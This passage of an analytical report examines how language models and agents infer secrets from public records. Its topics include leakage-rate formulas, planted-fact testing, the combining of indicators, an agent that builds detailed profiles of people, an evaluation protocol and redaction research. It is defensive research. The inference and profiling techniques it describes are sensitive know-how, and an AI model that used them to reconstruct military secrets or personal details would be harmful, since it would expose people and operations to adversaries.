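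The chatbots identified the right two-week period, but any newspaper reader could have done the same. Trump had publicly given Tehran 10 to 15 days from 19 February, which pointed to the first week of March, and the Geneva talks were due on 26 February. However, a senior US official had told Reuters that American forces would not all be in place until mid-March, which suggested a later date.

More prompting produced more exact answers, even though it added no new facts. Claude first warned that any specific date would be made up, but later chose a weekend. Grok's reasoning may also have been wrong. It tied the date to the outcome of the talks, but an Israeli defence official said afterwards that planners had set the date weeks in advance. The Jerusalem Post reported this in a follow-up that called Grok's answer a guess.

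The exercise would have been more useful if the journalists had asked for a probability for each day. Someone who knew only that an attack would come within those nine days would give each day an 11 percent chance. A chatbot that gave the correct day a 40 percent chance across many such tests would be inferring something about the timing from the public record.

### Separating leaks from guesses

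Al Ameen offers a formula for splitting a score into its parts:

accuracy = leakage rate × reading accuracy + lucky guesses

The *leakage rate* is the share of an adversary's questions whose answers the public record states or entails. *Reading accuracy* is the share of those questions that a particular reader, human or model, gets right. Lucky guesses are the reader's correct answers to the remaining questions, as a share of all questions.

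Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions about a planned naval deployment. The answers to 20 can be inferred from the public record, and the model gets 15 of those right. It also guesses 25 of the other 80 correctly, so its accuracy is 40 percent. Reporting that figure as the share of secrets the model inferred would overstate leakage, which accounts for only 15 of the 40 points.

The overall score also understates improvements in secrecy. If the Navy removes the answers to 10 of the 20 answerable questions, it halves the leakage rate. But a model that reads and guesses as well as before will get 7.5 answers from the record and about 28 from guessing, so its score drops only from 40 to about 36 percent. The score would mislead someone choosing between models, too. A model that read the same 15 answers correctly and replied "I can't tell" to the rest would score 15 percent, yet be more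 useful to a spy, because its answers could be trusted.

Al Ameen's test of six systems on sixteen invented firms shows how much guessing can contribute to a score. Each firm has a full set of private facts and a public record covering 18 months. The test asks questions a competitor or investor might ask, such as whether an acquisition is pending, and there are 1,842 scorable answers. Choosing the most common answer to each question, without reading anything, gets 479 right, whereas the best of the four language models got 212.

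Guessing does so well because the answer is usually "no". Most firms are not about to be bought, and firms don't announce that they aren't being bought. Similarly, most military units are not about to deploy in any given week.

For 56 of the 128 questions, none of the six systems gave a correct answer for any firm. These included the firm's total debt and how many months of cash it had left. The 56 can't be assumed safe, because the record may contain answers that all six systems missed. There were 61 such questions before Al Ameen added the sixth system.

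Two of the six systems were versions of Al Ameen's own analyser, which combines fixed rules and statistics with a small neural network that marks relevant passages. The analyser certifies an answer only if rerunning the same rule on the same passages produces the same result. The table compares these certified answers with the answers that the language models backed with exact quotations, and leaves out cases that the scoring could not settle.

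| Reader | Right | Wrong | Share right | Right answers that the cited evidence establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ameen's analyser | 42 | 3 | 93% | All 42, by its own replay check |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54 | 20 | 73% | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 78 | 56% | 3 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 156 | 158 | 50% | 42 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 90 | 93 | 49% | 27 |

The last column matters most to anyone who asks a chatbot to show its sources. Judges who did not know the correct answers checked whether each quotation supported the answer beside it. Often the quotation was genuine but did not support the answer, so even a correct answer with a genuine quotation may be a guess. For example, one model quoted a sentence about last year's accounts as evidence that no funding round was coming.

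The analyser certified an answer in fewer than 3 percent of cases, and its 93 percent is based on only 45 settled answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82 to 99 percent. The comparison also leaves out the strongest models available in late 2026, so a well-funded adversary could probably do better than these four.

### Planting facts in a copy of the record

To calculate a leakage rate, somebody has to decide which questions the record answers, and checking thousands of documents by hand is slow. Al Ameen's *injection protocol* avoids this by planting answers:

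1. Choose questions that no reader has managed to answer.
2. Write documents that state the true answers plainly, in the style of the existing record.
3. Add them to a copy of the record.
4. Ask the questions again, and trace each missed fact to the stage where the reader lost it.

An evaluator who plants facts in the record knows that it contains the answers, so they can attribute any miss to the system reading it. Al Ameen planted 235 facts in 63 short news articles. At first the analyser recovered only 15. It had extracted usable evidence for 193, but for most of these it lacked a component to turn the evidence into an answer. After Al Ameen added the missing components, it recovered 188, or 80 percent. The four language models recovered between 51 and 73 percent without such tuning.

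Al Ameen froze the analyser and had a separate language model rewrite the same facts as interviews, podcasts and analysts' notes. The analyser recovered 38 of the 233 facts that passed checking, or 16 percent, down from 80 percent on the first articles. Most of its earlier success had come from being fitted to the wording of those articles. Tests of other tools on their makers' own examples are likely to give similarly inflated results.

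Language models did much better on ordinary prose. In a further set of columns and interviews containing 363 facts, Mistral gave 254 correct answers supported by its citations and 22 wrong ones. The corresponding figures for an improved version of the analyser were 106 and 8. The models' errors therefore came mainly from answering when the text contained no answer, and less from missing answers that were there.

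These results are little direct evidence about military secrets. The firms are invented, and Al Ameen read their records many times while building the analyser. Nobody in the test was hiding anything or planting decoys. The records are items such as press releases, interviews and job advertisements, whereas an operation may leave flight tracks, phone locations and photographs. Many of the questions are about lasting conditions, such as who owns the firm, while an enemy may need to know a single date.

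The planted facts also did not test the mosaic effect, because each was stated in a single sentence that a reader could find without combining anything. An evaluator could test the effect more closely by splitting the secret among the signals company's leave calendar, vaccination order and freight booking, all planted in an invented record. The evaluator would then ask about the deployment with all three present, and again with each one removed in turn, to check that the model had combined them.

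### How indicators combine

An observer seldom has a document that states the secret, and must judge how much evidence several weak indicators provide together. Taken alone, each indicator multiplies the odds of an operation by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how often the indicator appears before an operation divided by how often it appears when none follows.

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of an air operation in any given week, so the odds are 2 to 98. A notice reserving airspace for refuelling appears before 50 percent of operations and in 5 percent of other weeks, which gives a ratio of 10. Extra tankers arrive at a nearby base before 50 percent of operations and in 10 percent of other weeks, which gives a ratio of 5. If the two indicators are independent, seeing both gives

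2/98 × 10 × 5 = 100/98, or a chance of about 50 percent.

Independence means that, once we know whether an operation is coming, seeing one trace makes the other no more or less likely. Here that is doubtful, because a training exercise also needs both airspace and tankers. Say that in ordinary weeks with a notice, extra tankers arrive 75 percent of the time, and that before operations with a notice they arrive 90 percent of the time. For an observer who has already seen the notice, the tankers have a ratio of only 90 ÷ 75, or 1.2. The calculation becomes

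2/98 × 10 × 1.2 = 24/98, or a chance of about 20 percent.

Both observers use the same traces, but the second knows that one exercise can produce both. The error from overlooking a shared cause can be much larger with ten traces than with two. A decoy exploits this error, as in June 2025, when a single decision produced all the traces of the B-2s flying west.

A language model reading the news risks the same error whenever twenty outlets repeat one official's remark. Al Ameen's analyser groups republished copies so that they count as one source. An evaluator can test whether a chatbot does something similar by giving it an invented history of past weeks with the frequencies above. The chatbot should put the chance of an operation at about 17 percent after the notice alone, 9 percent after the tankers alone and 20 percent after both. If it answers 50 percent after both, it is counting the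 exercise twice.

### Profiling people and organisations

In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer personal details from ordinary online posts. In one often-repeated example, a post complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that points to Melbourne. The researchers gave those models the text to analyse, but agents can now find it themselves.

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts with only a person's name and main affiliation. It writes search queries, scores the results for relevance and novelty, and reads the promising pages. It then adds, corrects or deletes facts in a profile, looks for gaps and searches again. The researchers tested it on 30 consenting computer scientists and checked every fact by hand.

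| Reader | Facts per person | Accuracy | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| GPT-4o with ordinary search and reasoning | 9 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The Gemini version cost less than $3 per person. It took slightly longer than the human experts but found about six times as many facts. The two GPT-4o rows used the same underlying model, so comparing them shows that repeated searching made most of the difference. When the models had no web access and relied on memory, they offered only a few facts per person, and nearly all were wrong.

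In a second study, 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds checked their own profiles. The agent, using GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92 percent. For one volunteer, the agent worked out a weekly journey between two cities and the location of the family home by combining location tags on restaurant and café posts, none of which revealed either fact on its own.

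The accuracy figure can overstate or understate the risk. At 93 percent, a profile of 96 facts contains about seven false ones, and a stranger doesn't know which. Many of the true ones are harmless, because the largest categories were people's accomplishments and their online accounts. But Chen and colleagues did not start from a fixed list of secrets, so their figure doesn't show what share of an adversary's questions the agent could answer. A profile can be 93 percent accurate whether or not it contains the one fact an adversary wants.

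Fixed questions again let a model guess correctly, and this is a bigger problem for people than for firms. Al Ameen found that the most common answer was right in 52.7 percent of cases for sixteen invented people, compared with 26 percent for the firms. A study that asks whether people have a partner, a degree or a regular bedtime will therefore produce a high score from very little evidence.

Profiling real organisations is also cheap, but the results are harder to score because outsiders don't know the correct answers. The most expensive of the four language models in Al Ameen's test cost $2.73 to read the public records of all sixteen invented firms, or about 17 cents per firm. Al Ameen also ran the analyser on 44 public documents about Apple. It answered 10 of the 128 questions, and two answers were plainly wrong, including one that named Apple as its own main competitor. A later version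 of the analyser mistook the number of Apple II computers once in use for the company's current number of customers.

Technical records revealed more than the text that Al Ameen had collected did. Firms publish internet address records so that email and websites work, and these records identified 13 suppliers of Apple and 23 of Palantir, a data-analysis company. None of these suppliers appeared in the text. Public logs of security certificates listed numbered Palantir servers, whose count rose from 38 in October 2023 to 483 in August 2026. The increase suggests a business trend that nobody announced, although server names are only an indirect measure of how much work a company has.

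### How well AI forecasts

Forecasting tournaments compare people and machines more cleanly because the questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so neither can have memorized the answers. By the end of 2026, the best AI systems performed roughly as well as professional forecasters.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly matches a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by about 20 points per question. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94 percent of the time. Individual professionals still have an edge, as four of the ten beat every bot. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 scored about 12 points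 below the professionals.

In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, people came first and second and an AI came third. One of the questions was whether the United States would attack Iran, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer cup and AI held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished that cup in the top two places in September.

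Another comparison is more disputed. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people chosen for their exceptional forecasting record. But the institute had last collected the human forecasts in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that sports or weather databases can settle some of the questions and that models copy prices from betting markets. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but both objections are reasonable. They don't affect the Metaculus matches in the same way, because the professionals and bots in those matches forecast the same events in the same months.

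These results make it hard to argue that models are too poor at weighing public evidence to threaten a secret, but they do not show that models can find secrets. A forecaster can do very well by knowing how often governments carry out their threats, without extracting anything from flight data. A model's estimate of a 30 percent chance of a strike this month may be an excellent forecast without revealing the day or the target.

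If an insider bets on a raid and pushes up the market price, a model that reads the price will produce a better forecast. The evaluator may then credit the model with deducing the raid when it has only passed on a leak. Running the test with and without market prices would show how much the forecast depends on them.

### Testing models on a real war

The Iran war let researchers test models on events that happened after their training. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) chose eleven moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions whose answers they could check. For each moment, they gave the models earlier news articles and asked for an analysis and a probability. The pool held 158 articles for the first moment and 1,787 for the last.

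On the eve of the attack, the models all described the danger of war as serious but differed on whether the Geneva talks were strong evidence against a strike or almost none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the American build-up had gained its own momentum, so sanctions and diplomacy could not remain the main strategy. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight to reports of progress and treated the build-up mainly as a way to apply pressure. However, Gemini described the build-up as genuine preparation for a campaign in one answer and called a diplomatic outcome most likely in another. Asking the same question in two ways is an easy way to check for such tensions.

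Using a recent war was sensible. Li and colleagues cite research showing that a model told to pretend it doesn't know an outcome behaves differently from one that doesn't know. But the test materials can also reveal later events. One question for 27 February refers to the "announcement of Operation Epic Fury", so the model can learn from the question that an operation has a name. An answer filed under 28 February discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, although the researchers' timeline dates that to 3 March. Either later news got into the articles, perhaps because a website had updated an old page, or the answer is filed under the wrong date.

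The choice of moments creates another difficulty. The researchers selected them afterwards, partly by asking five people in the region which events they remembered most vividly, so at almost every moment something dramatic had happened or was about to happen. A model that always predicted escalation could look perceptive, and the study includes no weeks of tension that ended quietly to test for this. Li and colleagues say the questions are aids to analysis and should not serve as a conventional benchmark.

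### A test protocol

A military command, data publisher or model developer could use the following protocol to find out what a model adds to an adversary's abilities. It relies on completed or invented operations, so nobody has to predict a live one.

1. **Fix the questions.** Before running anything, write down the questions, the permitted answers, the exact prompts, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. Ask for probabilities, and count every attempt. Pressing a chatbot until it names a date and then reporting the best date is not a test. Record refusals separately from wrong answers.

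2. **Choose the cases.** Include quiet periods, exercises and cancelled plans, so that false alarms count too. Real operations should have taken place after the model's training and be completely over, with no unit still relying on the same routines. Invented operations are safer and come with a full set of answers. People who have not seen the model's results should write the documents, in varied and untidy prose.

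3. **Enforce a cutoff date.** Give the model saved copies of documents instead of live web access. Ask somebody to check the documents and the wording of the questions for later information. Then ask the questions with no documents at all. Any correct answers in that run come from memory or guessing.

4. **Mark which questions the record answers.** Two people who know the truth should do this independently and settle their disagreements before seeing the model's answers. Their list gives the leakage rate. Plant some additional facts, including secrets split across several documents, to measure reading accuracy. Small samples give vague results: if a model reads 15 of 20 answerable questions correctly, its true reading accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent.

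5. **Calculate what guessing would score.** Suppose there are 100 test weeks and an operation follows in 20 of them. Always answering "no operation" is right 80 percent of the time, so a model with 80 percent accuracy may have learned nothing. For probabilities, evaluators often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Saying "20 percent" every week scores 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. A model has to score below that before its answers say anything about individual weeks.

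6. **Compare people with and without the model.** Assign analysts to the two groups at random and give both the same documents, search tools and time. Test the model alone as well. Suppose analysts answer 9 of the 20 answerable questions without the model and 14 with it, while the model alone answers 15. The model has added five answers to what an analyst could already do, and the analyst has added none to the model. Count wrong conclusions too, since a model that produces five more discoveries and thirty more false alarms may waste an enemy's time. The experts in Chen and colleagues' study worked without the agent, so the study can't show how much the agent would have helped them.

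7. **Remove documents and repeat.** Take out one item at a time, then combinations of items, and run each version several times, because a model's answers vary by chance. This also catches quotations that support nothing, since removing them leaves the answer unchanged.

8. **Protect the results.** A list of the combinations that revealed a secret is a set of instructions for revealing it again. Decide before the test who may see that list, and keep the answers away from the people and systems under test. Run the model on the owner's own computers where possible, because even the questions show an outside provider what the owner is worried about. Tell the affected owner first and allow time for repairs. Publish the method and the overall scores, and leave out the combinations that worked. Tests on real people need their consent. An evaluator working for the US government should also ask whether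 the report itself needs classification by compilation, even if every document in the test was public.

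## Deciding what a government should publish, withhold or remove

A test like this can show which combinations of documents reveal a secret, but an official still has to decide what to do with each document. That official is usually a release reviewer, who reads records before the government publishes them online or sends them to someone who requested them. The reviewer will miss the mosaic effect by considering each page by itself, but can't withhold every page that could conceivably help an enemy without withholding nearly everything.

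### Reviewing one document

In the signals company example, a newspaper has requested the freight booking because the Army seems to be overpaying for shipping. The booking reserves space for radio vehicles on a ship sailing on 10 June. The reviewer should start by naming the secret at risk, which here is that the company will deploy in June, because the booking can only be tested against a specific secret.

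The reviewer then has to find out what is already public. The Army's own website is only a small part of that, because other agencies' releases, archived pages and news reports also count. For example, the leave calendar might be public but not the medical order.

The booking adds the difference between a model's estimates before and after reading it. If a model that has read only the public record estimates a 10 percent chance of a June deployment, and the booking raises that to 60 percent, releasing the booking is risky. If the estimate rises only from 60 to 62 percent, the model can already infer most of the secret from the public record. Withholding the booking would then deprive the newspaper of its story and protect almost nothing, and the Army would do better to change the sailing date.

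| Choice | What the newspaper would get | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The whole booking | The booking adds little to what is public |
| Coarsen | The price and the number of vehicles, "shipped this summer" | The public and the enemy want different details |
| Delay | The whole booking, in September | The secret will soon expire |
| Redact | The booking with the unit and date blacked out | A few details carry the risk |
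| Withhold | Nothing | No edited version is safe |

The reviewer should pick the least restrictive choice that brings the estimate back near 10 percent. Here the newspaper wants the price and an enemy wants the unit and the date, so a less detailed version can give the newspaper what it needs without helping the enemy. The reviewer also needs to run the model on the edited version, because the edits can be a clue. If the Army blacks out sailing dates only for real deployments, an enemy can tell from a blacked-out date that the deployment is real.

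### One memo, two sets of redactions

*Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) gives an example of a review that went wrong. In 1987 William Cockell sent a classified message to Colin Powell, then on the National Security Council staff. The government later released the message twice, with different passages blacked out each time.

One version of the message showed that an earlier, blacked-out point had led to a discussion of restructuring the debt Egypt owed for American arms. The other version hid the references to Egypt but left in a question about whether one or both of the aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear. The Washington Post had reported in 1984 that Egypt had just let a nuclear-powered American warship through the Suez Canal for the first time. Rollings and Oard conclude from these three pieces of information that the message discussed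 how debt relief might help win passage for nuclear ships.

Either version might have been adequate alone. Reviewers can easily avoid this kind of mistake by searching for earlier releases of the same document before redacting it, and following the decisions made in them. Finding the newspaper article is much harder, because a reviewer would have to search everything ever published for facts that might fit.

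### Testing redaction on 4,000 stand-in secrets

Rollings and Oard tested whether software could help with that harder search. They used HotpotQA, a public collection of questions that generally require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles, and treated the answers to 4,000 of the questions as secrets. Each question came with ten short paragraphs, two of which together supplied the answer. One of those two served as the document under review, and the other nine paragraphs as the public record.

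As an example, they imagine protecting the fact that Jack Lemmon won a best actor award. One item names Lemmon as the lead actor in *The Apartment*, and another records that the film won the award for its lead actor. A reader needs both items to infer the secret.

The readers were GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, a specialised question-answering system called Beam Retriever, and an older neural network. Each reader first answered with all ten paragraphs. The researchers then removed one sentence at a time from the paragraph under review, which usually had about four sentences, and asked again. If a right answer became wrong, the removal counted as a protective redaction. For the two language models, the table shows results with the instructions that produced the most right answers.

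| Reader | Answered with nothing removed | Still answered whichever sentence was missing | One removal could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Retriever | 2,722 | 2,083 | 639 |
| GPT-4o | 2,370 | 1,380 | 990 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,935 | 903 | 1,032 |
| Older neural network | 1,697 | 1,436 | 261 |

The 2,083 cases include some that call for opposite decisions, so the total alone doesn't show that redaction is almost useless. In some cases, the nine public paragraphs were enough to reveal the answer, so a reviewer might as well release the tenth. In others, two sentences in the tenth paragraph each revealed the answer, so the reviewer should remove both. Some readers, most likely the two language models, may also have remembered the answer from Wikipedia. To separate these cases, a reviewer can remove the whole tenth paragraph and ask the question again. If the reader still answers correctly,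 the reader didn't need that paragraph.

Testing every possible removal is practical for a four-sentence paragraph but not for a long report. A 2,000-sentence report would need 2,000 runs to test each sentence and nearly two million to test every pair. A shortcut is to ask the model which sentence it relied on. GPT-4o proposed a protective redaction in 530 of the 990 cases where one existed (54 percent), which Rollings and Oard judged no better than picking at random. Llama succeeded in 54 to 62 percent of cases, depending on its instructions. Beam Retriever, a model built for this kind of question, succeeded in 602 of 639 (94 percent).

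GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might do much better. The scoring may also have put the language models at a disadvantage. Answers had to match the expected wording exactly, so some removals may have changed only a model's phrasing. This matters less for Beam Retriever, which copies its answers from the text. Still, the result is a good reason not to paste a document into a chatbot and black out whatever it suggests. A simple check is to remove the suggested sentence and ask the question again.

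### Why a redaction that stops one reader may not stop another

Readers can work out the same answer in different ways. Suppose the first sentence of a paragraph about *The Apartment* names Lemmon as the lead, and the third says the lead actor later starred in *The Odd Couple* with Walter Matthau. Removing the first sentence stops readers who relied on it, but others can still identify Lemmon if they know who starred with Matthau or find out from a public paragraph.

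Rollings and Oard found that the redactions that worked against GPT-4o stopped Beam Retriever in only 285 of the 639 cases where stopping it was possible, or 45 percent. Those that worked against Beam Retriever achieved 29 percent of the possible protection against GPT-4o. Even with GPT-4o alone, redactions chosen under one wording of its instructions achieved only 51 to 69 percent of the possible protection under another.

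Their method probably exaggerates the problem. When removing any one of several sentences would have stopped a reader, they chose the first in the paragraph, although removing a later one might have stopped more readers. A reviewer should instead test each candidate on several models and remove the sentence whose absence stops the most of them. This still doesn't protect against future models, which will all have access to the released document.

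A second experiment used a *knowledge graph*, a database of linked facts such as who starred in which film. Rollings and Oard hid 150 facts to serve as secrets, put a third of the remainder under review and treated the rest as public. Three programs then ranked each secret against 100 mostly false alternatives, and the researchers checked whether removing one fact lowered the secret's rank.

| Number of secrets | What happened | What a reviewer could do |
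|---|---|---|
| 21 | Every program could infer the secret from public facts alone | Release, since withholding comes too late |
| 46 | No program could infer it even with the new facts | Release |
| 35 | No single removal helped | Remove several facts, or withhold |
| 48 | Removing one fact helped against at least one program | Redact |

Withholding the new facts would therefore have done nothing to protect 67 of the 150 secrets from these programs. The proportion may be quite different for state secrets, since the 150 were random facts about subjects such as films and music.

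The program that was best at inferring secrets was not the best at protecting them. The weakest of the three programs at inference, which used simple rules, chose redactions that achieved 77 percent of the possible protection against the strongest. It proposed redactions for 39 of the 48 secrets, whereas the strongest program proposed them for only 17. But when the researchers chose secrets that clustered around the same people and things, as real secrets often do, the simple program's share of the possible protection fell to 26 percent. An agency choosing a tool should therefore test it on secrets that resemble its own.

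### Replacing a fact with a vaguer truth

Blacking out a sentence shows readers that something is missing. Al Ameen tested a defence that instead replaces a fact with a true but less specific statement. For instance, a firm might change "we have enough cash for seven months" to "we have enough cash for this quarter".

The defence lists which passages support each fact, then looks for a small set of changes that blocks every route to deducing it. If an adversary can deduce a merger from documents A and B or from B and C, changing B blocks both routes. If one route uses A and B and the other uses C and D, the owner has to change at least two documents. The software reruns Al Ameen's analyser on each proposed change to check whether the fact can still be deduced.

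It also allows owners to generalise a statement or change its timing. They may remove one only if they can explain why readers won't treat its absence as a signal, and they may never publish a false or misleading statement about something material.

Coarsening hid from all four language models every fact that rested on a single document, and it required 40 percent less editing than deletion. That is a good result for plain disclosures, but coarsening would need to work as well on facts split across several documents before an agency could rely on it for a military deployment.

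In another of Al Ameen's experiments, on sixteen invented people, planned decoys halved the number of correct answers from the program they targeted. As with the redactions, the effect did not carry over to a second program.

Coarsening can also hide failure from the public. A military that replaces "the aircraft could perform all its missions 25 percent of the time" with "availability was below target" has published a true statement that conceals how bad the problem is. The reviewer should blur the detail that an attacker needs, such as the radio frequency at which a radar fails, and keep what the public needs, such as how often the radar fails and what the repair will cost.

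### The Pentagon's weapons-testing reports

Congress created the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, formally the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after scandals such as M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. The office judges whether weapons are ready for combat before mass production, and publishes an unclassified report each year. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, says the office removed the links to 25 years of these reports from its public website on 30 July 2026. The office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*.

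The department's official explanation was the mosaic effect. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* quotes its argument that adversaries could use AI and other tools to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. An unnamed defence official said the reports had moved to a secure network so that only authorised personnel could read them. Readers now need a Common Access Card, the military's identity card, which requires an FBI background check.

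This concern is reasonable in principle, because a model could read 25 annual reports in minutes, follow one faulty component through them, and list every weapon that uses it. But the office's job is to state plainly when a weapon falls short, and an enemy can read in one report that a missile failed its test, without combining it with anything else. The law also already provides for sensitive findings. If a report is classified or restricted, the director must give Congress an unclassified, unrestricted version at the same time. To justify removing the unclassified reports, the department would need to show that together they reveal something its reviewers missed when clearing them one by one.

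Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats on the armed services committees, asked for that evidence on 12 August. Their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) asked what analysis had led to the removal and urged Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to restore the reports immediately. It contained 26 numbered questions and set a deadline of 26 August.

POGO says the removal appears to break the law. It cites the rule on unclassified versions and a statute requiring the Pentagon to post on a publicly accessible website the reports it must by law send to Congress. Neither provision, as POGO quotes it, makes an exception for operations security.

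Most of the letter was about staffing. In May 2025 Hegseth had ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. He projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would make the armed forces more lethal, ready and efficient, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Warren and Norcross said the cuts removed about 74 percent of the staff and almost 80 percent of the budget. The number of weapons programmes the office oversaw also fell, from 265 to 173 by the GAO count they cite, or from 251 to 152 by POGO's.

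After the cuts, a June review by GAO (2026) found that ending a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months, and that losing secure workspace had made classified work harder to oversee. Warren and Norcross quote GAO's warning that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops.

Critics suspected from the timing that the Pentagon wanted less scrutiny. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, who found it suspicious that officials gutted the office before proposing a $1.5 trillion budget. An earlier letter from the Office of Senator Warren mentioned press reports that the cuts were retaliation for adding Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system, to the oversight list.

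None of this proves the motive. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center told Responsible Statecraft that hiding the information proved American weapons were "garbage", but a government might also hide the faults of a good weapon. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, thought the reports had already lost most of their useful criticism. If he was right, both sides have a weaker case, because the public and any enemy planning to feed the reports to a model lost less on 30 July than it seems.

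The history is better evidence that AI was not the only reason. The Pentagon also pulled the reports from its website after the attacks of September 2001. Tom Christie, who ran the office at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Christie favoured restoring them, and they eventually returned. The Biden administration later tried to mark the reports as *controlled unclassified information* (CUI), which is unclassified information whose distribution the government restricts, but gave up after a public backlash.

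During that dispute, Responsible Statecraft (2022) argued that self-censorship was a bigger danger than the label. Officials who know what the military services dislike may leave out whole pages of analysis, which nobody can later request because they were never written. The same could happen to coarsened reports. Congressional staff who are allowed to see both versions should compare them and ask about every difference that hides a failure but nothing an attacker could use.

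### What removal can achieve once copies exist

The office had removed only the links to the reports. On 17 August, POGO found the files still on the same Pentagon website, where anyone who knew a report's address or used a search engine could open them. The unnamed official didn't deny this to Responsible Statecraft. POGO has since published its own collection of the reports and oversight lists.

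If the unlinked files still count as publicly available, the removal hid nothing from an adversary, but if they don't, it is hard to see how the department is complying with the law on posting reports. Deleting the files would resolve the contradiction but wouldn't retrieve the copies. The rule on reclassifying released documents reflects the same limit, because it includes a test of whether the government can recover them without attracting attention.

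Removal mostly affects people who don't know what they are looking for. A foreign intelligence service that follows American weapons has probably had the reports for years, and an AI agent can download POGO's collection in minutes. A citizen who wants to know whether a new helicopter works may look at the official page, find nothing and stop. Everyone else could also learn from the announcement that the reports were worth collecting.

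Removal can still be worthwhile when a page has been online for only a few hours and hardly anyone has seen it. An official who accidentally publishes a unit's travel dates should take them down immediately, change the dates if possible, and avoid drawing attention to the mistake. Some of the weapons reports, by contrast, had been public for 25 years.

Nobody outside has a copy of the next annual report, so withholding it could keep a newly discovered fault from an enemy, though faults in earlier reports would remain public. The official did not tell Responsible Statecraft whether future reports would appear only on the restricted network. Congress may decide that for the department. A December text of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section whose heading includes the "availability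 of annual reports". The heading in an earlier House version, listed by BillSponsor, mentioned only the office's deputy directors.

If the Pentagon wants to protect something in the next report, it could publish each test result on time and withhold technical details until engineers have fixed the fault. That would preserve the pressure to fix it. A permanent restriction would remove that pressure and leave soldiers with a faulty weapon, whose fault an enemy may discover in combat anyway.

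### The withheld F-35 report

Five weeks before the links disappeared, the Pentagon had stopped the public from reading a report by another watchdog, GAO, which has reviewed the purchase of the F-35 fighter every year since 2005. GAO completed its latest review on 25 June 2026, and the Pentagon decided that it contained CUI. GAO therefore released only the title, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter: Update on Production and Modernization Efforts*, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026). Jon Ludwigson, who supervised the work, said this had never happened to one of GAO's reviews of the purchase. Congress's four defence committees still received the full report.

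The stated reason for the restriction was the CUI label, not AI. The Pentagon did not specify which information needed protection, according to American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report*, so outsiders can't judge whether the restriction was justified. But it is hard to see why it had to cover every page, since a reviewer can normally redact only the sensitive paragraphs. Under the 2010 executive order that created the CUI category, the marking does not affect whether the law requires disclosure, so an agency refusing a request still needs a proper exemption.

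Much similar information was already public. In early June, GAO had reported that F-35s could perform all their assigned missions only about 25 percent of the time, down from 38 percent in 2021 (Pugliese, 2026, *Reports outline litany of F-35 problems, but is RCAF paying attention?*). The previous year's production review had found that aircraft arrived an average of 238 days late in 2024 and that a major upgrade was five years behind schedule. An enemy would probably care more about how many jets can fly than about how late new ones are delivered. The withheld report may contain something more sensitive, but nothing in the titles suggests it.

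The secrecy hurts taxpayers and allies. GAO estimates that keeping the American F-35s flying will cost $1.6 trillion over their lifetime. In its 2025 review, GAO recommended checking whether Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, could deliver on time, and the Pentagon planned to produce an assessment by June 2026. The public could have expected to learn the outcome from the next annual review. Britain, which flies the aircraft, has not seen the report, according to *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026). Canada's defence ministry, which plans to buy F-35s, won't tell Pugliese whether it has seen the report.

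### Freedom-of-information requests written by AI

Governments also have to decide what to release when people file freedom-of-information requests. American agencies received about 1.5 million of these in the 2024 fiscal year. A language model can now draft hundreds of precise requests in an afternoon, each addressed to the right office and citing the right regulation. This helps a local reporter who has no lawyer, but it also lets one person keep a small office busy for months.

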